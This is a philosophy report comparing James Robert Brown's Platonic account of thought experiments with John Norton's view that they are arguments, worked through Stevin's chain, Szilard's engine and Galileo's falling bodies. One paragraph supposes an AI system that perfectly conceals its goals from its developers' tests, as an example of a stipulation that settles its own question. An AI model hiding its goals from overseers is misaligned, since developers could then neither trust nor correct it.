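# Do Stipulated Premises in Thought Experiments Yield Knowledge? Brown's Platonic Account and Norton's Argument View

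## Stipulated premises and the question they raise

A thought experiment is an imagined situation that someone works through to draw a conclusion. Isaac Newton imagined two spheres joined by a taut cord in an otherwise empty universe, and concluded that space exists independently of the things in it. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give its user a lifetime of pleasant experiences. Most people say they would refuse to enter it, which suggests that they want more from life than pleasure. The Danish physicist Hans Christian Ørsted introduced the term "thought experiment" to philosophy in 1811, according to Stuart, Fehige and Brown in *Thought Experiments* (2018). Philosophers still have no agreed definition, but Stuart (2020), in an encyclopedia entry also called *Thought Experiments*, describes the usual phases: we set up a scenario, "see" what happens in it, and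 draw a conclusion.

Whoever sets up a thought experiment decides what the imagined situation contains and can change it at will. A laboratory apparatus, by contrast, may do something nobody expected, and that is a large part of why the experimenter learns from it. John D. Norton, in *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism* (2004), remarks that just imagining what the world might do "would seem futile", because it leaves out the world. Yet Einstein reached one of the basic principles of general relativity by imagining a physicist in an accelerating box. The central question of the field, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996, revised 2023), is how we can learn about reality just by thinking, if we can at all.

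Norton, a philosopher of science at Pittsburgh, and James Robert Brown, a philosopher at Toronto, have given the two best-known opposing answers. Their disagreement matters most for thought experiments whose main feature is stipulated.

### A chain on a frictionless slope

An example from mechanics illustrates nearly every point in the dispute. In 1586 the Flemish engineer Simon Stevin considered a chain draped over a frictionless triangular prism, with a long gentle slope on one side and a short steep one on the other. Does the chain slide, and if so, which way?

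Stevin's trick was to close the chain into a loop that hangs down below the prism. If the loop began to slide, each link would move into the place of the next, the arrangement would look exactly as it did before, and the sliding would never stop. The prism would be a perpetual motion machine. Such machines are impossible, so the loop stays still. The hanging part is symmetrical and pulls equally on both sides, so removing it leaves the balance as it was, and the original chain must stay still too. The result is more useful than it looks. The weight of chain on each slope is proportional to the slope's length, so two weights on frictionless slopes of equal height balance when

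weight₁ / weight₂ = length₁ / length₂.

That is a fact about mechanics, and Stevin reached it without building anything.

A *stipulation* is something we decide to treat as true of an imagined situation, without evidence that it is true of the world. For example, Stevin stipulated that the slopes have no friction. He had not measured a frictionless slope and did not need to believe that one existed.

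A *premise* is any statement from which an argument starts. A stipulation becomes a premise as soon as someone reasons from it, but many premises are not stipulations. Stevin also relied on the impossibility of perpetual motion, which he could not simply stipulate. If it were false, his argument would fail as an account of real weights on real slopes. Einstein's rotating disk, which Norton uses as an example, also combines stipulated and unstipulated premises. Einstein stipulated a rigid disk in uniform rotation. He then relied on special relativity, which is supported by evidence, for the claim that a measuring rod contracts along its direction of motion. Rods along the rim therefore contract while rods along a radius do not, so more rods fit round the rim than π times the number that fit across the disk. The geometry an observer measures on the disk is therefore not Euclidean.

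A *conditional conclusion* has the form "if the stipulation holds, then this follows". Stevin's is that if the slopes have no friction, the chain stays at rest. The "if" part is the *antecedent*. A person can be entirely confident of a conditional conclusion while knowing that its antecedent is false, and most people who accept Stevin's result are in that position.

*Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism* (Brown, 2004) describes *empiricism* as the view that all our knowledge of the world ultimately derives from sense experience. An empiricist will say, for instance, that we know perpetual motion is impossible only because people have watched so many wheels and pendulums run down. The physicist Ernst Mach said roughly this about Stevin's chain. He thought the answer seems obvious because experience has given us a store of "instinctive knowledge", most of which we have never put into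 words.

*A priori knowledge* is knowledge whose justification does not rest on sense experience, such as the knowledge that there is no largest whole number. Brown insists that it need not be certain, and points to the many false theorems that mathematicians have believed. Empiricists can accept a priori knowledge in logic, and Norton allows that people may learn logical truths by pure thought. He and Brown disagree over whether anyone has a priori knowledge of *nature*, such as how bodies fall or chains balance.

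### Three jobs a stipulation can do

We are allowed to assume anything in a thought experiment, but how much we can learn from the result depends heavily on the kind of assumption. We may be settling details that make no difference, removing a disturbance, or assuming the very thing in dispute.

Irrelevant details are the easy case. Newton's other famous thought experiment on space involves a spinning bucket of water. Anyone imagining the bucket must imagine it made of something, but Norton (2004), in *On Thought Experiments*, observes that wood and leather serve equally well. Einstein imagined a large chest in remote space with a "being" pulling on its rope, and told his readers that the kind of being was immaterial. Norton thinks such details are typical enough to belong in a definition. His 1991 definition requires a thought experiment to posit a hypothetical or counterfactual state of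 affairs and to include particulars irrelevant to the generality of the conclusion. A detail is irrelevant if the conclusion survives any change to it, which a reader can test by changing the detail and going through the reasoning again.

Making the slope frictionless also isolates the question Stevin wanted to answer, whether gravity pulls equally on both sides of the chain. On rough slopes, friction could hold the chain still even if gravity pulled harder on one side, so we could learn nothing about balance from its stillness. Physicists constantly leave out factors in this way, and they are usually right to. But the reader often has to trust that the omitted factor is irrelevant to the question, and that trust can be misplaced.

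Norton, in *The Worst Thought Experiment* (2018), gives a case where he thinks it was. In 1929 the physicist Leo Szilard imagined a gas consisting of a single molecule in a box. Sliding a partition into the middle traps the molecule on one side. The gas then occupies half its former volume, and its entropy has fallen by k log 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The second law of thermodynamics forbids this unless entropy rises elsewhere to compensate. Szilard proposed that the compensating rise comes from finding out which side the molecule is on. This requires that the other steps create no entropy, so in the standard version the partition has no mass and slides without friction.

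It sounds harmless. But the partition, as Norton points out, is itself a warm object, and random thermal motion gives it an average kinetic energy of kT/2 at temperature T, whatever its mass m. Setting mv²/2 equal to kT/2 gives a typical speed

v = √(kT/m),

which grows without limit as m shrinks towards zero. A massless partition would not glide quietly into place. It would rattle about at enormous speed, and forcing it to stay put would create entropy. Norton calculates that completing any single step at this scale, with odds of only 20 to 1 that it does not undo itself, creates at least k log 20 of entropy, or about 3k. The quantity everyone had been arguing over, k log 2, is about 0.69k. Szilard's engine runs on the random motion of a molecule, so random thermal motion was the subject of the inquiry, and the idealisation removed it from every part of the apparatus except the one where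 it was wanted.

Norton holds a minority view of the physics. Most of the later literature keeps Szilard's engine but attributes the entropy increase to erasing the record of the measurement rather than to measuring, and in 2012 experimenters reported in *Nature* that they had confirmed the increase from erasure. Norton rejects that report. Even without settling this dispute, one can accept his warning that a stipulation can decide the question while seeming only to remove a nuisance.

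Other stipulations obviously decide the question. A thought experiment might stipulate that an AI system perfectly conceals its goals from its developers. *Perfect concealment* here means that no test in a stated class can tell a system with hidden goals from one without them. If the developers' tests all belong to that class, they will not expose the system. This conclusion only restates the stipulation, so reaching it takes no reasoning about AI systems. The thought experiment also gives no evidence about whether such a system could exist or how likely anyone is to build one.

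The hidden-goals machine closely resembles the "zombie" in the philosophy of mind, a being that behaves exactly like a conscious human but is not conscious. Norton dismisses zombies, saying that the conventions of storytelling license us to contemplate "hokum that would otherwise never survive scrutiny". This seems to me too quick as a general rule, because we can still use such a stipulation to find out what else would have to be true. Stuart describes a family of views on which thought experimenters resemble children playing cops and robbers. They set some things as true in the game and then use its rules to work out what else is true there. But they cannot count what they stipulated at the start as a discovery.

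It makes little sense to judge a stipulation good or bad without knowing what the thought experimenter was trying to find out. Stipulating a frictionless slope helps us work out how weights balance, but it is useless for predicting whether a parked cart will roll away, because that depends mostly on friction.

### Where the dispute began

For most of the twentieth century, few philosophers worked on thought experiments. In their *Introduction* to a journal issue on the subject, Fehige and Stuart (2014) recall Brown's joke that in 1986 a person could become an expert on it in a long weekend. That year Brown published his first paper on thought experiments, and Tamara Horowitz and Gerald Massey held a conference for philosophers and scientists at the University of Pittsburgh's Center for Philosophy of Science, from 18 to 20 April. The proceedings, Horowitz and Massey's *Thought Experiments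 in Science and Philosophy* (1991), present both positions, with Brown's "Thought Experiments: A Platonic Account" directly before Norton's "Thought Experiments in Einstein's Work". Brown says that he and Norton came to their views independently in 1986. Brown's book *The Laboratory of the Mind* also appeared in 1991. Norton reviewed it two years later, and the two have argued on friendly terms ever since.

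Brown answers that in a few thought experiments the thinker perceives a law of nature with the mind's eye, much as an experimenter sees the reading on a thermometer. The resulting knowledge is a priori because it uses no new observation, and it is fallible because the mind's eye can err as ordinary eyes do.

Norton answers that a thought experiment is an argument in pictorial or narrative form. We learn about the world from it only through ordinary deductive or inductive inference from premises we already had from experience.

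Fehige and Stuart report that few philosophers accept either Brown's account or Norton's, and that many have looked for something in between. Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026), however, adopt Norton's view in *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*, which recommends thought experiments to researchers who study how people use computers. In their version, an author picks a scenario that captures the relevant features, however unlikely it is, and after that only deduces.

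### What Brown does not claim

In this report, *Platonic idealisation* is the thesis that removing disturbances from an imagined case is what lets the mind see the underlying law, so the mind sees the law more clearly as the case becomes more perfect. Neither the name nor the thesis is Brown's, although someone could try to build the thesis from materials he provides. It is easy to misread him as holding it because frictionless planes and massless partitions appear so often in this literature.

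Brown says that idealisation is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a thought experiment. It is not sufficient because someone who works out how a body moves along a frictionless plane may only be doing a calculation. It is not necessary because some thought experiments idealise nothing. His example is Schrödinger's cat, which is shut in a box with a device that will kill it if a radioactive atom decays. We can see the difficulty this raises for quantum mechanics without imagining away friction, air or anything else. Brown also thinks philosophers have made too much of whether a thought experiment could be carried out for real, since what matters is whether we can get the result by thinking.

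Brown's case for a priori knowledge of nature rests on intellectual perception, which he claims for only a few thought experiments. To use his account in support of an imagined scenario, someone would have to show that working through the scenario gives us a glimpse of a law, and making it flawless would not be enough to show this. Brown's best candidate for such a glimpse is Galileo's argument about falling bodies.

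## Galileo's falling bodies, step by step

Galileo's *Two New Sciences* (1638) is a conversation among three friends. Salviati speaks for Galileo, Simplicio defends Aristotle, and Sagredo is a curious layman. They discuss a claim they attribute to Aristotle, that bodies fall through the same medium at speeds proportional to their weights, so that a stone ten times as heavy as another falls ten times as fast. Sagredo says he has tested this, and that a cannon ball of a hundred pounds or more, dropped from 200 cubits (roughly 100 metres), does not land even a span (the width of a spread hand) ahead of a half-pound musket ball. Salviati replies that a short argument can refute the claim without a test.

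Salviati first gets Simplicio to agree that every falling body has a definite speed fixed by nature, which only force or resistance can change. Simplicio also grants that if a slow stone is tied to a fast one, the slow stone will hold the fast one back a little and the fast one will hurry the slow one along. So if a large stone falls at a speed of 8 and a small one at 4, the two tied together must fall at less than 8. But together they make a stone larger than the one that fell at 8, so if Aristotle is right, they must fall at more than 8.

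The argument uses three premises:

- Heavier bodies fall faster than lighter ones.
- Two joined bodies weigh the sum of their separate weights.
- A faster body and a slower one, once joined, fall at a speed between their own.

These premises are inconsistent. If speed is strictly proportional to weight, stones of 8 and 4 units tied together should fall at a speed of 12, but the last premise keeps the pair below 8. As Schrenk (2004) sets out the argument in *Galileo vs. Aristotle on Free Falling Bodies*, Salviati needs only the weaker claim that more weight means more speed. An Aristotelian who let speed rise with the square root of weight would therefore face the same contradiction.

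Simplicio is "all at sea" because he cannot see how added weight could fail to increase the speed, "or, at least, not to diminish it". Salviati answers that the small stone adds no weight to the large one while both are falling. We feel a load on our shoulders because we are holding it up, and if we fell as fast as the load, it could not press on us. This is good physics, but it is an odd answer because Salviati has just counted the pair as a bigger stone to get his contradiction. Levinas (2023), in *A critique of one of Galileo’s mental experiments*, treats this as an inconsistency in Galileo. A more charitable reading is that Salviati borrowed the addition of weights from Simplicio to refute him.

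### How an Aristotelian could reply

A contradiction shows that at least one premise is false, but not which one. Salviati blames the premise that heavier bodies fall faster. Schrenk, acting as Aristotle's advocate, blames the other two. If the stones have become one body, it has no slow part to hold back a fast one, and it falls at its own natural speed of 12. If they are still two stones with a string between them, the slow one drags on the fast one, but there is no single body of 12 units for Aristotle's law to apply to. Salviati gets his contradiction only by treating the pair as two bodies when he works out the drag and as one body when he works out the weight. Strohminger, in *Two ways of imagining Galileo's experiment*, also thinks the usual reading has the Aristotelian counting far too many things as bodies, and looks for a version that works against a stricter notion of body.

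Tamar Szabó Gendler (1998), in *Galileo and the indispensability of scientific thought experiment*, systematically examined the ways an Aristotelian could avoid the contradiction. Picha (2011), in *How to Reconstruct a Thought Experiment*, lists four of them. An Aristotelian could say that joined bodies have no determinate natural speed, or that they have no determinate weight. He could say that speed and weight both average out in bodies that are merely tied together and both add up in bodies that have fused. Or he could make speed and weight depend on how firmly the bodies are connected.

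Gendler rules out these escapes with two principles. Physical facts determine the speed and weight of joined bodies, as they do for any other bodies, but they do not determine how many objects a system contains. Whether we call two tied stones one thing or two is up to us, so our choice cannot make them fall faster. Someone who imagines the stones dismisses the escapes at once, whereas someone who writes out the argument has to add the principles as premises. Gendler takes this as a sign that the imagined case can justify more than the bare argument.

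Simon Blackburn's version makes the escapes look even worse. In it, the connecting rod of a heavy falling dumbbell is shaved down until it parts. The dumbbell is one heavy body until that moment and two light ones afterwards, so on Aristotle's rule a dumbbell of 12 units would suddenly slow from a speed of 12 to 6. Schrenk concedes that this is unbelievable, given what we know about falling things, but denies that it is contradictory. He even finds a criterion for when two bodies become one in Salviati's remark about weight. On this criterion, stones tied together at rest become one heavier body, while stones that meet in mid-fall remain two. An experiment would quickly refute that rule, but Salviati had promised to do without one.

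Levinas defends Aristotle differently. Aristotle's law concerns natural motion, in which a heavy body moves toward its place at the centre of the Earth. Once two unequal stones pull on each other, neither is moving naturally, so the speed of the pair cannot refute a law about natural fall.

These replies save Aristotle from contradiction, but they make a stone's speed depend on the state of a string or on when somebody tied it. Most people would reject that because of beliefs they already have about how bodies behave. So Grundmann, in *Platonism and the A Priori in Thought Experiments*, seems right that even the refutation of Aristotle needs substantial background knowledge. He leaves open at that point whether the knowledge is empirical or a priori.

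### From "Aristotle is wrong" to "all bodies fall alike"

Brown thinks that once Salviati has refuted Aristotle, the right account is "perfectly obvious": the heavy ball, the light ball and the two together all fall at the same speed. In his view the thinker perceives a law of nature at this step.

Denying that heavier bodies always fall faster does not logically imply that all bodies fall at the same speed. Schrenk points out that lighter bodies might fall faster, or that different bodies might follow different rules. Brown himself suggests that objects could fall according to their colour, with red things falling faster than blue ones. Galileo's argument could not refute this theory, because sticking two red things together does not make something even redder.

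Brown uses the colour example to show that Galileo's law is not a truth of logic, and he is right. But the example also raises a problem for his account. If the thought experiment cannot rule out that colour affects how bodies fall, then anyone who concludes from it that all bodies fall alike must already have assumed that colour makes no difference, and we can ask what justifies that assumption.

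The example depends on a distinction physicists draw between *extensive* properties, such as weight and volume, which add when we join bodies, and *intensive* properties, such as temperature and colour, which do not. Two bodies of 50 kilograms make one of 100 kilograms, but two bodies at 50 degrees do not make one at 100 degrees. Brown argues that Galileo's pattern works against any theory on which bodies fall at different rates because they have different amounts of some extensive property. If we join two bodies with different amounts of it, such a theory implies that the pair falls both faster and slower than the quicker body. He regards this general result as a priori knowledge too, since it goes far beyond anything we have experienced.

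He also leaves readers to work out whether Galileo's argument would refute the "fifth force" that some physicists once proposed, which would make bodies fall at slightly different rates according to their chemical composition. It would not, because composition behaves like temperature. If we tie a piece of aluminium to a piece of lead, the proportion of aluminium in the pair lies between the proportions in its parts, so the pair's speed could also lie between theirs. We would have to look for a fifth force by measurement.

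Galileo himself once held a theory of this kind. El Skaf (2018), in *The Function and Limit of Galileo’s Falling Bodies Thought Experiment*, traces the argument back to *De Motu*, a manuscript from around 1590. There, Galileo used the same two joined bodies to show that weight as such makes no difference to speed. He then argued that bodies in a void fall at speeds proportional to their *specific weight*, or density, so gold would fall faster than wood. These claims are consistent because a piece of gold tied to a piece of wood has an average density between those of its parts.

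So Galileo understood his own argument well and still believed that bodies of different materials fall at different speeds. Brown can reply that the mind's eye is fallible and that Galileo had not yet looked hard enough, but this makes it difficult to keep calling the law perfectly obvious. Even in 1638 Salviati infers only that large and small bodies fall at the same speed "provided they are of the same specific gravity", and Sagredo adds that nobody would expect cork to fall as fast as lead. El Skaf complains that most philosophers omit this restriction. The historian Palmieri (2005) finds it unclear whether Galileo ever "thought" the thought experiment.

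### A derivation that closes the gap

Norton (1996), in *Are Thought Experiments Just What You Thought?*, replies to Brown that the supposed leap relies on an unstated premise, that the speed of a falling body depends only on its weight. In Picha's summary, Norton first writes out the refutation of Aristotle and then adds this premise. Suppose speed increases with weight, at whatever rate. Wherever it does, we can find two bodies that should fall at an intermediate speed when joined, even though the pair weighs more than either body alone. So speed cannot increase with weight anywhere. Each step is ordinary deduction, and the thinker does not need to perceive anything.

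The following derivation is this report's own. It reaches the same conclusion from weaker assumptions about how speed varies with weight. Bigaj (2022), in *Is the Galilean law of free fall an a priori truth?*, gives a close relative, which assumes that speed varies continuously with weight. Write v(w) for the speed at which a body of weight w falls, and assume, besides the addition of weights, that:

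- speed depends only on weight, so that each weight has a single speed v(w);
- speed never falls as weight rises, though it may stay the same;
- the speed of a joined body never lies outside the speeds of its parts.

Join two bodies of equal weight w. Each falls at v(w), so the pair cannot fall at any other speed. The pair weighs 2w, and therefore

v(2w) = v(w).

Add another body of weight w. The parts now weigh 2w and w, but they fall at the same speed, so v(3w) = v(w). We can continue in this way for as long as we like, which gives

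v(nw) = v(w) for every whole number n.

Two weights are *commensurable* if both are whole multiples of some smaller weight u, as 8 pounds and 5 pounds are both multiples of one pound. Any two bodies with commensurable weights fall at v(u), so they fall at the same speed.

Some pairs of weights, such as 1 and √2, have no common unit. But √2 lies between 1.4 and 1.5, and bodies of weight 1.4 and 1.5 both fall at v(1). Since speed never decreases as weight increases, a body of weight √2 falls no slower than the first and no faster than the second, so it also falls at v(1). We can bound any other weight in the same way, so all bodies fall at the same speed.

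Joining equal bodies has some advantages over joining unequal ones. Neither stone drags on the other, so Levinas cannot object that their motion is forced. The derivation also excludes the theory that lighter bodies fall faster, whereas Schrenk excludes it by running Galileo's argument a second time with "faster" and "slower" swapped. An Aristotelian can still insist that two fused stones have a new, higher speed, but he then openly rejects the premise about joined bodies.

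The derivation also never passes through a contradiction, which may reassure readers who wonder how a contradiction could lead to a positive result. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so someone who reaches one must withdraw an assumption, and the logic does not specify which. *Prioritised adaptive logics* do specify this. They rank the premises by how firmly we hold them, and when premises clash, the reasoner gives up conclusions that rest on the weaker ones and continues from the rest. Logicians can model Galileo's case this way, with Aristotle's law near the bottom of the ranking. The contradiction is therefore no reason to think that reasoning by argument must stop here, though we still have to justify the ranking and the premises.

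### Where the premises come from

We know that weights add because we have used scales.

The origin of the premise about joined bodies is less clear. El Skaf reports that Galileo supported it in *De Motu* with everyday cases. A piece of wood falls through air faster than an inflated bladder, and the two tied together fall at a speed in between. By 1638 he had replaced these examples with the principle that only force or resistance can change a body's natural speed. Bigaj calls the premise's status "somewhat murky" and argues that it cannot be a simple generalisation from free fall, because no body in free fall ever hastens or delays another. Grundmann suggests that a Platonist could deny that following the thought experiment relies on general knowledge of how speeds combine.

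The Platonist has a reasonable case when the stones are equal. If two identical stones fall side by side at the same speed, a slack thread between them never pulls on either, and we hardly need experience to see this. But we are still assuming that joining the stones does not itself affect their speed. Our experience of glue, string and snapped rods supports that assumption very strongly, and it is not obvious what else does.

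Aristotle and Galileo could both accept that a heavier body never falls more slowly than a lighter one, and Simplicio retreats to this claim when he says that added weight should at least not reduce the speed. The derivation uses this premise only for weights without a common unit. Gruszczyński (2020), in *Parts of Falling Objects*, notes that the usual reading of Galileo also tacitly rejects the idea that lighter bodies fall faster.

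The derivation relies mainly on the premise that weight alone determines how fast a body falls. This is false in air, where, as Salviati observes, gold leaf floats down while a nugget drops. Norton makes the leaf into a parachute and ties it to a nugget. The pair falls more slowly than the nugget alone, but no contradiction follows, because a compact nugget as heavy as the pair would have a different shape, so it need not fall at the same speed.

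Brown, too, points out that real cannon balls land before musket balls released with them. Salviati admits a gap of two finger-breadths and tells Simplicio not to hide Aristotle's error of ninety-nine cubits behind it. The gap widens in longer falls. Levinas uses a simple formula in which air resistance is proportional to speed. A body of mass m then approaches a final speed of mg/k, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and k measures the resistance. For bodies of the same size and shape, this final speed is proportional to weight, much as Aristotle said. Norton therefore accepts the step to equal fall only in special cases, such as very heavy, compact objects in very thin media, and elsewhere calls it "a clumsy fudge or a stumble".

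Taking the air away does not rescue the premise, because speed might depend on the *ratio* of two properties that both add. Bigaj and Levinas both use electric charge to show this. Set gravity aside and let an electric field pull on two bodies of mass 1, with charges of 8 and 4. Acceleration is proportional to charge divided by mass, so in suitable units the bodies accelerate at 8 and 4. Joined, they have a charge of 12 and a mass of 2, and accelerate at 6. The faster body hastens the slower, and the slower holds back the faster, just as Salviati requires. Yet the two bodies really do accelerate at different rates. Bigaj proves that this holds in general, since

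(q₁ + q₂)/(m₁ + m₂)

is always a weighted average of q₁/m₁ and q₂/m₂ when the masses are positive.

The example also limits Brown's claim about extensive properties. Charge is extensive, and a more highly charged body does accelerate more than a less charged body of equal mass. Galileo's pattern of argument does not refute this law, because joining the two bodies also doubles the mass. The pattern works only against theories in which speed depends on one extensive property alone.

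Falling under gravity could have worked in the same way. A body's *gravitational mass* determines how hard the Earth pulls on it, and its *inertial mass* determines how strongly it resists being accelerated. In a vacuum its acceleration is

a = (gravitational mass / inertial mass) × g.

If this ratio were slightly higher for gold than for copper, gold would fall slightly faster, and a gold ball tied to a copper one would fall at a speed in between. We could accept everything Salviati says about joined bodies without noticing a problem.

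Galileo relied on observation when he extended his conclusion to different materials. Salviati says that gold is the only metal he knows of that sinks in quicksilver, but that in air a gold ball would finish less than four fingers ahead of a copper one after falling 100 cubits. The difference shrinks as the medium gets thinner, so Galileo concluded that it would vanish if there were no medium. El Skaf notes that Galileo called this only "highly probable", and that his theory of 1590 also predicted shrinking differences, though not that they would vanish. To decide between the theories, Galileo considered a lead ball and an inflated bladder of the same size. The lead ball gets further ahead, in proportion, the longer they fall. Their densities stay the same, so the difference in density should not have a growing effect, whereas air resistance increases with speed. According to Levinas, experiments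 established that inertial and gravitational mass are proportional, from Galileo's own work with pendulums and inclined planes to the far more precise tests by Loránd Eötvös and Robert Dicke in the twentieth century.

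## Brown's account: seeing a law of nature in thought

Brown claims a priori knowledge of nature for only a small number of thought experiments, which he identifies by their effect on theories. *Destructive* thought experiments count against an existing theory. At 16, Einstein wondered what he would see if he ran fast enough to catch up with a beam of light. Someone running along a pier beside an ocean wave sees a hump of water that stays level with them, so Einstein should have seen a light wave standing still. But in James Clerk Maxwell's theory, light exists only because changing electric fields produce magnetic fields and vice versa, so a motionless light wave is impossible. Brown reads this as a refutation of Maxwell's theory combined with the common-sense view of motion at the time.

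A theory can also be free of contradiction but conflict with something we firmly believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes Schrödinger's cat as a thought experiment that reveals this kind of conflict. Quantum theory, as Niels Bohr interpreted it, seems to imply that the cat in the box is both alive and dead, but we are sure that no cat is both.

*Constructive* thought experiments develop or support a theory, and Brown divides them into three kinds, as Rowbottom explains in *Intuitions in Science*. *Mediative* ones help us work out what follows from a theory we already have. Newton's cannon seems to be one. It fires balls further and further, until one falls as fast as the Earth curves away beneath it and so circles the planet. A calculation would give the same result, but the cannon helps a reader understand why the moon stays in orbit. *Conjectural* ones present something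 that needs explaining, and we then propose a theory to explain it. *Direct* ones lead straight to a particular theory, as Stevin's chain led to his rule about weights on slopes.

Brown calls a thought experiment *Platonic* if it is both destructive and direct, meaning that it refutes one theory and establishes another. He thinks Galileo's thought experiment about falling bodies did this, and that only Platonic thought experiments let us perceive a law of nature.

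Rowbottom finds the line between direct and Platonic cases arbitrary. Suppose Stevin had first believed that for any open chain there is some prism it will slide off. His thought experiment would then have destroyed a theory as well as establishing one, so it would have counted as Platonic, even though the reasoning would have been the same. It is hard to see why a thinker should perceive a law only if somebody already held a rival theory. Brown could answer by counting all direct thought experiments as Platonic, but he would then have to include Stevin's, which by his own account relies on the impossibility of perpetual motion.

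### A perception, then a statement

Brown's main idea comes from a comparison with real experiments. A laboratory result may need a great deal of theory and calculation, but at some point the experimenter has to look at something, such as a thermometer, a streak in a cloud chamber or a piece of litmus paper. So a real experiment goes from a perception, together with background beliefs, to a statement of the result. Brown thinks that some thought experiments have the same structure, except that the perception is an *intuition*, by which he means a perception of an abstract object without the senses. On Norton's view, a thought experiment goes from statements to a statement, with no perception in between.

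Brown and Norton agree that we "see" something in an ordinary sense, since anyone following Galileo pictures two balls falling. Brown claims that we also see a law, and that seeing it differs from both picturing the balls and drawing an inference. He compares the dispute to an old one about Descartes's "I think, therefore I am". The word "therefore" suggests an argument, but Brown thinks it would be a grossly invalid one as it stands. He prefers to say that Descartes notices directly that he exists when he notices that he is thinking.

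Someone might have an intuition without being able to say what it was or when it came. Brown compares such a person to a chicken-sexer, who can tell male from female day-old chicks by looking but doesn't know which features reveal the difference. We can therefore perceive something without knowing how we perceive it. But we can check a chicken-sexer's judgments by letting the chicks grow up, and critics complain that Brown offers no comparable way to tell good intuitions from bad ones.

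The thinker imagines a situation and thereby establishes what Brown calls a *phenomenon*. In Galileo's case, the phenomenon is presumably the joined balls falling at the same speed as either ball alone. According to Stuart (2012), in *James R. Brown, The Laboratory of the Mind*, a review of the second edition of Brown's book, the same phenomenon refutes the old theory and supports the new one by suggesting something about the laws of nature.

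Newton's two spheres illustrate how a phenomenon differs from a theory. The phenomenon is that the cord between them stays taut although the spheres do not move together. Newton explains this by saying that the spheres are rotating with respect to space itself, and concludes that space exists. George Berkeley and Ernst Mach rejected this conclusion, but Brown points out that they disputed the phenomenon instead of offering a better explanation of it. They denied that the cord would be taut, or said that the spheres would move together if it were.

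Brown calls a reply of this kind a *counter thought experiment*. Mach also imagined a very thick, massive ring turning around a stationary bucket, and held that the water would climb the sides just as it does when the bucket spins. Few readers will feel sure of that. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry that Brown co-wrote, a counter thought experiment need only be plausible enough to raise doubt, much as a defence lawyer need only suggest another way the crime could have happened.

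Brown uses these cases against Norton. He thinks that if people can attack a thought experiment by denying its phenomenon, then producing a phenomenon must be something other than inferring one statement from another. This does not seem to follow, because "the cord would stay taut" is a statement, and people often reject each other's premises.

The phenomenon is also narrower than the law, since it concerns one pair of balls rather than all falling bodies. A thinker has to judge what this pair would do before seeing anything more general, so Brown's intuition of a law cannot explain that first judgment. That judgment could come from ordinary experience of dropping things.

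### No new data, and no truth of logic

Brown's first argument for a priori knowledge of nature is short. Grundmann spells it out in roughly these steps:

1. We gain knowledge from Galileo's thought experiment.
2. No new observations enter while we carry it out.
3. Knowledge that we gain without new observations is a priori.
4. So our knowledge of Galileo's result is a priori.
5. Galileo's result is not a truth of logic.
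6. So we have a priori knowledge of nature that goes beyond logic.

Brown's example of red things falling faster than blue ones supports the fifth step. He calls the argument a *prima facie* case and says it is not yet decisive.

The third step is doubtful. A detective may finish collecting evidence on Monday and work out who the murderer is on Tuesday without observing anything new. What she knows still rests on Monday's observations. Norton thinks that thought experiments also rest on earlier observations, and that these are enough.

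A Platonist can answer with the stronger claim that Galileo's result depends on no observations, new or old. Grundmann thinks she can make this claim about Stevin's chain as well as Galileo's stones. He doubts that a person who sees that the chain will rest relies on the general principle that perpetual motion is impossible.

Brown cannot accept this defence of Stevin's case, because he says in a passage Rowbottom quotes that the assumption about perpetual motion is logically, and perhaps also psychologically, central to Stevin's argument. The defence is still available for Galileo's case, but it concerns only what a thinker has in mind. It does not explain why she is justified in ignoring everything about a body except its weight, which she must do to conclude that all bodies fall at the same rate.

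Experience might also inform a judgment without supplying any premises. A hiker who wonders whether she could jump across a stream might picture the jump and judge that she would make it. She has not argued from facts about her legs, and she could do the same at home with no stream in view. But the judgment is only as good as her practice at jumping, so Grundmann counts it as empirical knowledge. He takes this view of imagination as a skill shaped by experience from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, and suspects that it may explain physical thought experiments better than Brown's account does.

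Rowbottom gives a good reason to think experience plays a part in Stevin's case. Brown says the chain may slide left, slide right or stay still. Rowbottom sees infinitely many other possibilities, such as the chain sliding for a few seconds and stopping, exploding, or turning into a bird and flying away. All of these are logically possible, yet hardly anyone considers them. Like Mach, Rowbottom suspects we expect the chain to stay still because we have met similar situations, such as hanging a coat on a peg.

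A Platonist could reply that experience sometimes only gives us the concepts we need. Nobody could think that red is a colour without having seen colours, but once we have the concepts, we do not need evidence to know it. Perhaps dropping things likewise teaches us only what weight and speed are. In the case of the stream, though, practice does more than supply the concept of jumping, because it makes our judgments about jumps reliable. The Platonist would have to show that a person with the right concepts and a badly trained imagination would still get Galileo's result, and nobody seems to have shown this.

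She could also argue that Galileo's result goes too far beyond our experience for experience to explain it, as Brown says of his generalisation to all extensive properties. But scientists constantly generalise beyond their samples, and the example of the charged bodies shows that Brown's generalisation was too broad.

Even a sound version of the argument would not show that anyone perceives a law, so Brown needs a separate argument for that. Grundmann notes that we might instead have an innate grasp of "folk physics", an idea he credits to Gendler. A person born with this grasp would not have learned it from experience, so her knowledge might well be a priori in Brown's sense. But she would know how stones fall because of how her mind is built, without having perceived anything abstract.

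### From Gödel's sets to laws of nature

This second argument starts from mathematics. The logician Kurt Gödel held that sets exist independently of us and that we have "something like a perception" of them. His evidence was that the axioms of set theory "force themselves upon us as being true". He thought mathematicians use these perceptions to build and test theories, much as physicists use what they see. Brown says that he presents this view dogmatically, on Gödel's authority, and argues for it elsewhere.

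Brown also needs an account of what laws of nature are. For David Hume, a law is a regularity that we have noticed and come to expect. Fire has always been hot, so we expect the next fire to be hot, and there is no further connection between fire and heat for us to find. Brown thinks this account makes laws depend too much on us, since there would be no laws if nobody had expectations. He also thinks it counts too many regularities as laws. Suppose every book that is ever in Bob's office is in English. We could come to expect any book we took from his shelf to be in English, and we would never be wrong, but this regularity is not a law of nature.

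In the 1970s, David Armstrong, Fred Dretske and Michael Tooley independently proposed that laws connect *universals*, which are properties that many things can share, such as being a raven or being black. If it is a law that Fs are Gs, then being F makes it necessary to be G. Armstrong writes this as

N(F, G),

where N stands for the relation of necessitation. The corresponding regularity is a statement about individual things:

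for every x, if x is F, then x is G.

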